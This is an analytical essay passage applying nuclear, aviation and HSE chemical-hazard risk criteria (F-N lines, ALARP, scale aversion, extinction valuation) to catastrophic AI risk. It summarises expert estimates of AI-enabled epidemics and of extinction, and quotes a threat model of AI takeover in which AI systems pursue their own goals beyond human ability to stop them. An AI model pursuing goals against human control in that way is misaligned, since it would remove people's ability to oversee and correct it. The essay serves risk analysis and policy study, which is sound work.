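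The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first to apply probabilistic risk assessment systematically to nuclear reactors. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the method became much more influential after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older analyses had struggled to predict. A modern assessment can include thousands of accident sequences and has up to three levels. The first estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged, the second how likely the containment is to fail and release radioactive material, and the third how much the release would harm people and the environment.

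### Targets for reactors and aircraft

Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and the chance of a large radioactive release to be below 1 in a million. However, the commission adopted these figures as safety goals, not as strict licence conditions. The French threshold for core damage is 1 in 100,000. In Britain, they found that numbers matter less and that operators mostly have to show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

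If a reactor just meets the American target for core damage, no more than 1 in 100 core-damage accidents may lead to a large release if it is also to meet the target for large releases. The containment building and other safeguards have to prevent a large release in the rest. Both targets apply to events that come before any deaths, so a regulator can use them without estimating how many people a release would kill. But the targets are the same for a remote reactor as for one near a large city, unless the regulator adds rules on where companies may build.

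Aircraft regulators also limit failures rather than deaths. The United States and Europe require any technical failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from records showing roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these accidents caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They decided that new designs should do no worse, which meant at most one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided that limit equally among them.

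The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each type of failure, so more than one flight hour in a billion can end in a crash. If a fleet flew 10 million hours a year, each of the 100 types would destroy an aircraft about once a century, and together they would destroy about one a year. The target also leaves out most crashes caused by pilots' mistakes or bad weather.

### Requirements that don't depend on probability

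Engineers can't rely on these estimates alone, because they may have missed a way the accident could happen. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five sectors combine probabilities with fixed requirements. To meet a fixed requirement, a company has to show that its system can survive a particular failure, however unlikely.

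A nuclear operator may have to show that emergency cooling would protect the core even if a major coolant pipe broke and the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. Similarly, an aircraft must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even if the manufacturer can show that its engines hardly ever fail.

Sectors differ in how much they rely on probabilities. Banks mainly use them to estimate possible losses, but supervisors also test whether banks could survive a specified recession or market crash. At the other extreme, the US Navy runs SUBSAFE, a programme meant to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. Its officials certify a submarine only on evidence that somebody can check, such as measurements and test results. They do not accept probability estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them, although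 engineers sometimes use these estimates to study new technology like lithium-ion batteries.

The finding is convincing for four of the sectors but weaker for cybersecurity, where the main example is a system that scores how severe a software flaw is, largely without considering how likely anyone is to exploit it. A score that leaves out probability still doesn't show that a computer network could survive an attack.

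Touzet and colleagues argue that AI regulators, too, should combine both approaches, and that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Their survey supports the first claim better than the second. An aircraft that can survive the loss of one engine may still crash for another reason, and HSE told the public in its nuclear guidelines that there is no such thing as "nil risk". Touzet and colleagues also recognise that fixed requirements would be hard to write for today's AI models. Nuclear engineers can list the pipes that might break and use physics to work out the consequences, but nobody can yet make such a list for a general-purpose model or prove how it would behave.

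## Should many deaths in one event count for more than the same deaths apart?

The Dutch limits on chemical accidents become much stricter than the British ones as the death toll rises. Whether that makes sense depends largely on *scale aversion*, which means giving more weight to deaths in one event than to the same number of separate deaths.

Suppose that a danger will kill one person on average in a group of 100. It could do so in at least three ways:

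| Form of the danger | Each person's risk | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Two or more die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain death | 100% for one person, 0% for the others | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate risks | 1%, independent of the others | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Shared risk | 1%, and either all die or none do | 99% | 0% | 1% |

A regulator who looked only at expected deaths would rate the three options equally. Many people would object to the certain death because one person carries the whole risk, and a scale-averse person would object to the shared risk because it could kill everyone. Separate risks seem a good compromise, but choosing them for both reasons raises a problem.

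### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney described the problem in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). A simple version needs only two people, whose independent risks of death are *p* and *q*. Both die with probability *pq*, and exactly one dies with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. If D(1) is how bad one death is and D(2) is how bad two are, then

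expected badness = (*p* + *q*) × D(1) + *pq* × [D(2) − 2D(1)]

Sharing the risk more fairly leaves *p* + *q* unchanged but increases *pq*. For example, *pq* is 0 if one person faces certain death and the other faces no risk, but 0.25 if each faces a 50% risk, because both might then die. A regulator who prefers the fairer split must therefore think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, or D(2) < 2D(1), whereas scale aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad.

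The same reasoning applies if other people are already certain to die, so each extra death must count for less than the one before. In the group of 100, a regulator who followed this rule consistently would prefer the shared risk to every other option.

The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich think this limits its relevance to real catastrophes (*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, 2017). If the 100 people instead drew lots and the loser died, everyone would face a 1% risk and there would be no chance of a second death, so fairness and avoiding catastrophe would not conflict.

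The other assumption is that only the number of deaths matters. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, points out that this omits how the odds arise. People may prefer risks they can partly control, such as those of driving, to a single gamble that somebody else takes for the whole group. They may also think it wrong to put all the risk on one person, whatever the final toll. A regulator who weighed fairness as well as the death toll could choose separate risks without contradiction. Keeney's result is a good reason not to express fairness and scale aversion through one formula for the death toll, but it doesn't settle whether scale aversion is right.

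### Reasons to give large accidents extra weight

A hospital that can treat ten people with severe burns may be unable to treat 100, so some patients who would have survived a smaller accident will die. These extra deaths belong in the estimated toll. If an analyst has counted them there, giving the accident extra weight for the same reason would count them twice.

Other losses would not appear in the death toll. A village that loses half its adults in an afternoon may also lose its school, its main employer and most of the people who could have looked after the orphans. The same number of deaths spread across a large country would not do this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument, comparing a 1 in a million chance of losing 200 million people with the certain loss of 200. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports his view that losing 200 million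 people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200.

However, these losses depend on who dies as well as how many. The US president and vice president avoid flying together so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should take the same plane if one of four aircraft has a hidden defect and nobody knows which. Each person's risk is 1 in 4 either way. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve, whereas if they fly together there is a 75% chance that nobody dies.

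An accident can also be a sign of further danger. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff concluded that no formula based on the number of deaths, N, could represent an accident's effect on society, partly because people take accidents as signals of future trouble. They considered the common practice of weighting an accident by N^α. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is 2, an accident that kills 100 people has as much weight as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

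Some large accidents matter more because of what they reveal about other risks, but so do some small ones. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet it changed how engineers and the public thought about similar reactors. A bus crash that kills 30 people on an icy road may reveal almost nothing new. If an accident shows that 100 other plants share a dangerous fault, a regulator should raise its estimate of the deaths those plants will cause, but it doesn't also need to give extra weight to the deaths that have already happened.

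Governments have another reason to worry about large accidents. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* quotes the agency's definition of societal concerns, which includes the possibility of many deaths in one event provoking a political response and damaging the institutions responsible for protecting people. Losing trust in a competent regulator could lead to more deaths later. But avoiding political embarrassment is a poor reason to spend money that could save more people elsewhere.

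### What the public wants

The main argument against scale aversion is that a death is no worse for the victim when others die at the same time. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. One would prevent a disaster that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people, and the other would prevent 50 separate deaths. If officials weight each accident by the square of the number of deaths (N²), the disaster scores 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 and the separate deaths score 50. They would prevent the disaster, and on average 40 more people would die than if they had prevented the separate deaths. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, thought decision makers had a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible".

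Linnerooth-Buyer replies that governments spend money on many things that don't extend anyone's life, and nobody thinks this irrational. That is fair, but it justifies parks and museums better than it justifies a safety budget that saves fewer people than it could. The argument would be stronger if the public wanted regulators to give priority to large accidents, but most surveys suggest that the public doesn't.

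Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on how people choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people tended to accept the more catastrophic option, in three they tended to avoid it, and three were mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, and more than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents.

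The best-known contrary result comes from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked people to choose between separate risks and a certain death, as in the opening table, except that nobody knew who the victim would be. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death. But when other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks. Twenty-two senior French officials also showed strong scale aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been considering how a disaster would affect them personally.

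People's willingness to gamble with many lives at once depends heavily on how the question is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. One would leave exactly 400 dead, and the other had a 1 in 3 chance that nobody would die and a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 would. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. Because the preference reverses so easily, it is a weak basis for a policy of counting deaths in one event for either more or less than the same deaths apart.

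The studies also provide little evidence about the largest disasters, since most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises. Somebody who treats 200,000 deaths as hardly worse than 100,000 may be unable to imagine the difference. People may also be reacting to something other than scale, such as blame. In *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007) found that people gave clear priority to preventing rail deaths over the deaths of car drivers. But the questions described the drivers as mainly responsible for their own accidents. When the researchers used a statistical model to remove that difference, the value of preventing a rail death was only 1.16 times that of preventing a death in a car.

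### HSE's return to expected deaths

HSE commissioned that research and later moved away from scale aversion in its calculations. Its software for chemical sites produced both an expected number of deaths and a score that gave large accidents extra weight. In guidance since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because recent research had questioned the extra weight. O'Donnell reports that a review for HSE found some support for considering scale when making the final decision, but most opinion was against including it in the calculations.

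O'Donnell also warns that extra weight could reward people for dividing a project into small pieces. Suppose a developer wants to build houses where a gas cloud could kill 100 residents. With N² weighting, the project scores 100² = 10,000 for each expected gas cloud. If the developer splits the project into ten applications, with 10 possible deaths in each, and officials assess them separately, every application scores 10² = 100, for a total of 1,000. The total score falls by 90%, although the cloud would still kill 100 people.

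The British line, F(N) = 0.01/N, does not add this kind of extra weight. At a site with only one possible accident, it allows 0.01 expected deaths a year regardless of the accident's size. The Dutch line is scale averse because it allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year from an accident that kills 10 people but 0.00001 from one that kills 100. But even the British line can give strange results when a site has several possible accidents.

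### Evans and Verlander's objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Two invented sites illustrate how a decision can be unreasonable. Site A has only one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens on average 1.1 times in 10,000 years. Site B, described earlier, follows the British line exactly from 1 to 1,000 deaths.

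| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more | 0.00011 | 0.0001 |
| British limit for such accidents | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Largest possible death toll | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.011 | 0.075 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Site B has nearly seven times as many expected deaths as Site A but passes. Scale aversion can't explain this, because Site B has almost as many accidents that kill at least 100 people, and some of them are far worse. With N² weighting, Site A scores 1.1 a year and Site B scores about 20. Site A fails because the result depends only on the point where a site's curve is highest relative to the line. Site A's curve is 10% above the line at 100 deaths, and having no other accidents doesn't offset that.

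The inconsistency appears when a regulator treats two sites as one. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example that works equally well with the British line. One plant has an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, and another has one that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. Each plant exactly meets the limit. If one company bought both and the regulator doubled the limit, we would expect the pair to exactly meet the doubled limit.

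But the two plants together would have 0.0011 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, against a doubled limit of 0.002. Accidents that kill 100 would be at half their limit. The pair would therefore reach at most 55% of the limit, and the company could make both accidents about 80% more frequent and still pass, simply because the regulator grouped the plants together and not because the danger had changed.

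Evans and Verlander recommend first deciding how bad each death toll is, then minimising the average harm. A regulator who thinks all deaths matter equally would use expected deaths. One who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad could score an accident with N deaths as N², or use some other weighting. Either way, Site B would be worse than Site A, and the score for two plants combined would be the sum of their separate scores.

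F-N curves remain useful even if this is right, because they show where the expected deaths come from. The criticism applies to using a line as a pass mark. Rheinberger and Treich describe regulators who first use such a line to rule out options, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. They think the main weakness of this approach is that the limits lack a good theory behind them. A line may still be a sensible warning that a site needs closer study, particularly since estimates for the largest accidents tend to be the least certain. But that uncertainty would be a reason to leave a safety margin even if every death counted equally.

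### When nobody is left to recover

A disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. If deaths in one event count the same as separate deaths, the technology in the opening example is about as bad as the drug, apart from the damage its disaster would do to survivors and their institutions. That damage could be very large, but a regulator can at least try to estimate it. Other considerations apply to a disaster that could end civilisation or kill everyone.

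The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation had existed for only a few thousand, so extinction might prevent almost all of human history.

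In a world of 8 billion people, the war that kills 99% would leave 80 million survivors and some chance of recovery, whereas extinction would leave none. If the survivors' numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. But they might fail to rebuild civilisation, and a permanent collapse could lose much of what Parfit valued even if some people survived.

Parfit's argument differs from scale aversion. With N² weighting, killing everyone is only about 2% worse than killing 99%, because 1/0.99² is about 1.02. A modest extra weight on large death tolls could not produce the enormous difference Parfit saw. His argument also doesn't require anybody to die in a disaster. If everyone became infertile but lived out a normal lifespan, the future generations would still be lost.

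Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of future generations counts. Some argue that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who are never born lose nothing. On that view, extinction would still be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but the missing generations would add little to how bad it was. Parfit's argument also depends on future lives being good on the whole.

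The choice greatly affects any calculation. Rheinberger and Treich describe an estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. He multiplied a population of 12 billion by $28 million per life, a figure he deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of extinction. The calculation covers only the people who would be alive in 2100. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the total is much too small.

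### Losses without a limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes might have no upper limit. His *dismal theorem*, which concerned climate change, combines the idea that each further loss of consumption does more harm as people become poorer with the idea that the probability of an outcome may fall only slowly as its severity increases. Statisticians call this slow decline a *fat tail*.

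As a simplified example, suppose the harm from a fall in consumption is 1/C − 1, where C is the fraction of today's consumption that remains. The harm is then 9 if people keep a tenth of their consumption and 99 if they keep a hundredth.

| Consumption that remains | Harm | Probability with a fat tail | Expected harm | Probability with a thin tail | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
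| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

In the fat-tailed case, each further row adds about 0.01, so the total grows without limit if the table continues forever. In the thin-tailed case, the total never gets much above 0.01. The first row is the same in both cases, and a century of observations might not be enough to distinguish them. Weitzman thought that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could therefore break down for fat-tailed risks.

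William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm keeps rising without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition would imply that society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, and people do not behave that way.

The harm in the example also has a natural limit, because the dead cannot become poorer. If extinction replaced every outcome below the third row, and its harm were finite, the total would be finite too. Weitzman recognised that such a limit would avoid infinity, but the answer would then depend heavily on where the analyst set it. Nordhaus's reply is convincing against an infinite expected loss, but the regulator must still decide how bad extinction would be.

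Weitzman compared a society facing its own destruction to a person deciding how much to give up for a better chance of survival. Neither this comparison nor Parfit's view of future generations implies that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 apart. A regulator could therefore use expected deaths to assess chemical plants, as HSE came to prefer, and still set a far stricter limit on anything that could end civilisation.

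## What limits would major-hazard criteria set for AI?

HSE designed its societal limit for chemical sites, not for hazards that could kill a million people. But a regulator who wanted a numerical limit for AI could start by extending the British line, F(N) = 0.01/N, and the Dutch line, F(N) = 0.001/N², to higher death tolls.

| Accidents that kill at least | British line allows one every | Dutch line allows one every |
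|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people | 10 million years | 10 trillion years |
| 1 million people | 100 million years | 10¹⁵ years |
| 1 billion people | 100 billion years | 10²¹ years |
| 8 billion people (everyone) | 800 billion years | 6.4 × 10²² years |

The technology in the opening example kills a million people once every 10,000 years on average, 10,000 times as often as the British line allows. The line's limit for the death of everyone is about 1 in 10¹² a year. A technology that just met this limit would cause human extinction, on average, once in a period about 58 times the age of the universe.

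If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk of being killed by it would also be one in a million. HSE considers that level of individual risk broadly acceptable, but the same risk is 800,000 times over the British line for societal risk.

The two limits differ because only the individual limit allows more expected deaths as the exposed population grows. For a single type of accident, the British societal line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, however many people are exposed. The individual limit allows one expected death a year for every million people exposed. If an accident would kill everyone exposed to it, the limits are equal at 10,000 people, a plausible number of neighbours for a chemical plant, since 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01. With 8 billion people exposed, the individual limit allows 8,000 expected deaths a year, while the societal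 line still allows 0.01.

Applying one chemical site's risk limit to a worldwide technology makes little sense for ordinary deaths. HSE gives electricity as an example of something that carries an individual risk of about one in a million a year but saves many more lives than it takes. At that rate, electricity would kill 8,000 people a year worldwide, and nobody would propose switching it off. However, electricity can't kill all 8 billion people at once. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about future generations has reason to want a much stricter limit on extinction risk than one in a million, though the argument doesn't imply the specific figure of 1 in 10¹².

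That figure is also far lower than anyone could show the natural risk of extinction to be. HSE finds F-N curves useful partly because they allow comparisons between industrial accidents and natural disasters. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so by the rule of three, the yearly chance of natural extinction could be as high as 1 in 100,000. Even this evidence is biased toward survival, because nobody would be here to count the years if humans had died out.

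### Published estimates of an AI catastrophe

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

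Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study.

The British line would allow such an epidemic once in 10 million years, so a yearly chance of 1.5% is 150,000 times the limit. Even the experts' baseline of 0.3% is 30,000 times the limit.

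The study also shows why a simple pass/fail limit would be of little use here. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. But the remaining 0.1 percentage points is still 10,000 times the British limit, so the regulator would record a failure with or without the measures.

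*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

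The best-known figures for extinction come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A regulator who gave every respondent equal weight would use the mean, which is more than three times the median.

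Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. He doubts that these are independent judgements, because the models have probably learned from what people have written, including earlier survey results.

Other groups have given very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event before it began, but they had chosen to attend and the question was slightly different. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also lists an estimate of below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who has long dismissed these fears.

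A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that existential risk was not a major concern. But a researcher could worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction a "not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

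Comparing these estimates with HSE's limits means turning them into yearly risks. The survey question had no deadline, so the table shows the researchers' median spread evenly over a century, with LeCun's figure spread the same way. The table also counts every catastrophe covered by the survey question as killing everyone, which overstates the number of deaths.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Times over the British line | Each person's yearly risk of death |
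|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic killing over 100,000, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 150,000 | At least 1 in 5 million |
| Additional epidemics from lone attackers | 0.85% | 1.2 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| Extinction, LeCun | Below 1 in a million | Up to 800,000 | Below 1 in a million |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median researcher | 1 in 2,000 | 400 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Extinction, Hubinger | Above 1% | More than 8 billion | Above 1 in 100 |

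The British line hardly distinguishes between these estimates, since a risk 100,000 times lower than LeCun's figure would still exceed it. By the criteria for individual risk, however, LeCun's figure is in HSE's broadly acceptable region, the lone-attacker estimate is near the bottom of the tolerable region, and the researchers' median is five times the upper limit for the public. If only 1 in 10 of the outcomes in the survey question killed everyone, and the others killed nobody, the median would fall to 1 in 20,000 and would be tolerable.

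Paul Christiano's estimate is harder to compare with these criteria because it concerns AI takeover, which might leave many people alive. Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI models on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them any more than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it.

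Paul Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In that interview he spoke as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI board.

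Suppose he is right about the 10%, but a takeover would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing any particular person. Everyone's yearly risk would then be 1 in 10,000, exactly HSE's upper limit for the public. If a takeover were any deadlier, HSE's framework would rule out the activity almost regardless of its benefits. A regulator who trusted such an estimate would not need a special limit for catastrophes to reach this result.

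### One model, one company or the whole world?

So far, the comparison has set the risk from all the world's AI against a limit meant for one site. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power with practice in AI, where developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require particular safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the greatest risk they would accept from each type of harm, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. Behrens and Özcan found that in other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable.

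Whoever sets the limit has to say what it covers. Suppose that a regulator uses the British line and allows each AI model a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If 50 models each just meet the limit and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 50/100,000,000 = 1 in 2 million

The total risk is then 50 times the limit, even though every developer has complied. To keep the world's total at 1 in 100 million, the regulator would have to limit each model to 1 in 5 billion. Aircraft regulators similarly divided their limit among about 100 types of failure. But an aircraft's designers know which systems are on board, whereas an AI regulator may not know how many models exist, and anyone with a copy of an open model can make another version.

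HSE's limit for a site covers a "single major industrial activity", which could be all the chemical units that one company controls in one place, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. By analogy, a regulator could treat everything one AI developer runs as a single activity, so that the developer could not gain a larger allowance by splitting one model into ten. But ten developers would still have ten allowances, so somebody would need to limit the total, which for extinction means the worldwide total.

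Adding up the models' risks also assumes that they fail separately. If all 50 always failed together from a common cause, the chance of a disaster would stay at 1 in 100 million, but the disaster might kill more people. For misuse, the danger depends mainly on the weakest safeguard, because an attacker who can try every model needs only one that will help. Making 49 models safer would achieve little if the fiftieth were just as capable but still easy to misuse.

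This creates a difficulty for developers who judge a model by its *marginal risk*, which is how much it changes the risk compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many organisations increasingly use this measure, though they choose different baselines. Suppose that each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 compared with the models already available. After 50 releases, the yearly chance has risen by 1 in 200, even though each developer could truthfully call its own increase small.

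### How much risk is growth worth?

A limit on harm also doesn't account for what people would lose by obeying it. HSE's ALARP test includes the cost of precautions, and it is easier to extend to AI than the societal line.

Removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would save 8,000 expected lives a year. At the £1.65 million per life in HSE's old guidance, that would be worth about £13 billion a year, and the suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit would allow spending of up to £130 billion. AI companies could conceivably spend that much on safety between them. Removing a 1% yearly chance, which is closer to Hubinger's estimate, would be worth about £130 trillion a year even without the multiplier, more than the world's output. This result shouldn't be taken literally, because HSE's figure is for small changes in risk in one rich country. But it suggests that at such a high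 risk, almost any safety measure would pass the test, including a long pause in development.

The economist Charles Jones has considered more directly how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI system before switching it off. While it runs, people's consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. After T years, the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T), and consumption is e^(0.1T) times its starting level. Society chooses T to maximise

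(chance of survival) × (the value of being alive at that level of consumption)

Each additional year with the system brings an expected loss of 1% of the value of being alive and a 10% gain in consumption. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes the ratio is six today. It rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

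How quickly the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, usually written γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink much faster and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With starting consumption set to 1, the ratio at consumption c is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ is 3. Setting each of these equal to 10 gives the following results:

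| Curvature, γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A small change in the formula for wellbeing can shift the result from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to stopping within five years. Economists often use values of γ from 1 to 3, so the model alone can't determine how much risk to accept. All three rows still allow far more risk than any of HSE's limits, because their yearly risk of 1% is 100 times the upper limit for the public.

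In the model, starting the system is worthwhile at all three curvatures only if the yearly growth rate is more than six times the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10% a year, the risk must be below about 1.7% a year. If AI brought a 10% chance of extinction each year, growth would have to exceed 60% a year to justify even a brief run.

### The cost of delay

AI might also prevent deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Jones finds, in a version of his model where AI halves ordinary death rates, that society should accept far larger risks, even when γ is 2 or 3.

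A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each year 1% less than the one before. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of life to them. If AI cut their annual chance of dying to 0.5%, the future would be worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01) ≈ 67 years. People who cared only about their own survival would accept a one-off chance of up to 25% that AI killed everyone, because 75% of 67 is about 50. The gain doesn't shrink as they get richer, so the curvature of utility no longer gives them a reason to refuse large gambles.

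This reasoning counts only people who are already alive. It also compares having AI now with never having it, while most people who favour caution want to delay the most dangerous systems, not give them up forever. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 6 million more deaths. That is 0.075% of the world's population, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

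The argument from delay is therefore strong for anyone who thinks that the risk is tiny or that waiting would not reduce it. LeCun puts the total risk below 0.01%, so on his view safety could never justify a delay. The argument is much weaker on Christiano's estimates, unless the extra year would do nothing to reduce the risk.

### Bans without a number

Some people object to negotiating an acceptable probability at all. HSE thinks some consequences are too extreme to risk at any likelihood, and it criticises pure cost-benefit comparisons because they set no upper limit on risk. It describes two situations in which no available measure can make an activity tolerable. In one, as with the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, nobody could be confident that any precaution would work. In the other, experts consider the precautions adequate but the public does not, perhaps because people doubt that companies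 will always follow them.

Both situations could plausibly arise with AI, but outright bans have been rare in practice. HSE gives very few examples from workplace safety law, and they concern dangers such as certain lead glazes in pottery, where people had already seen the harm and manufacturers had a substitute.

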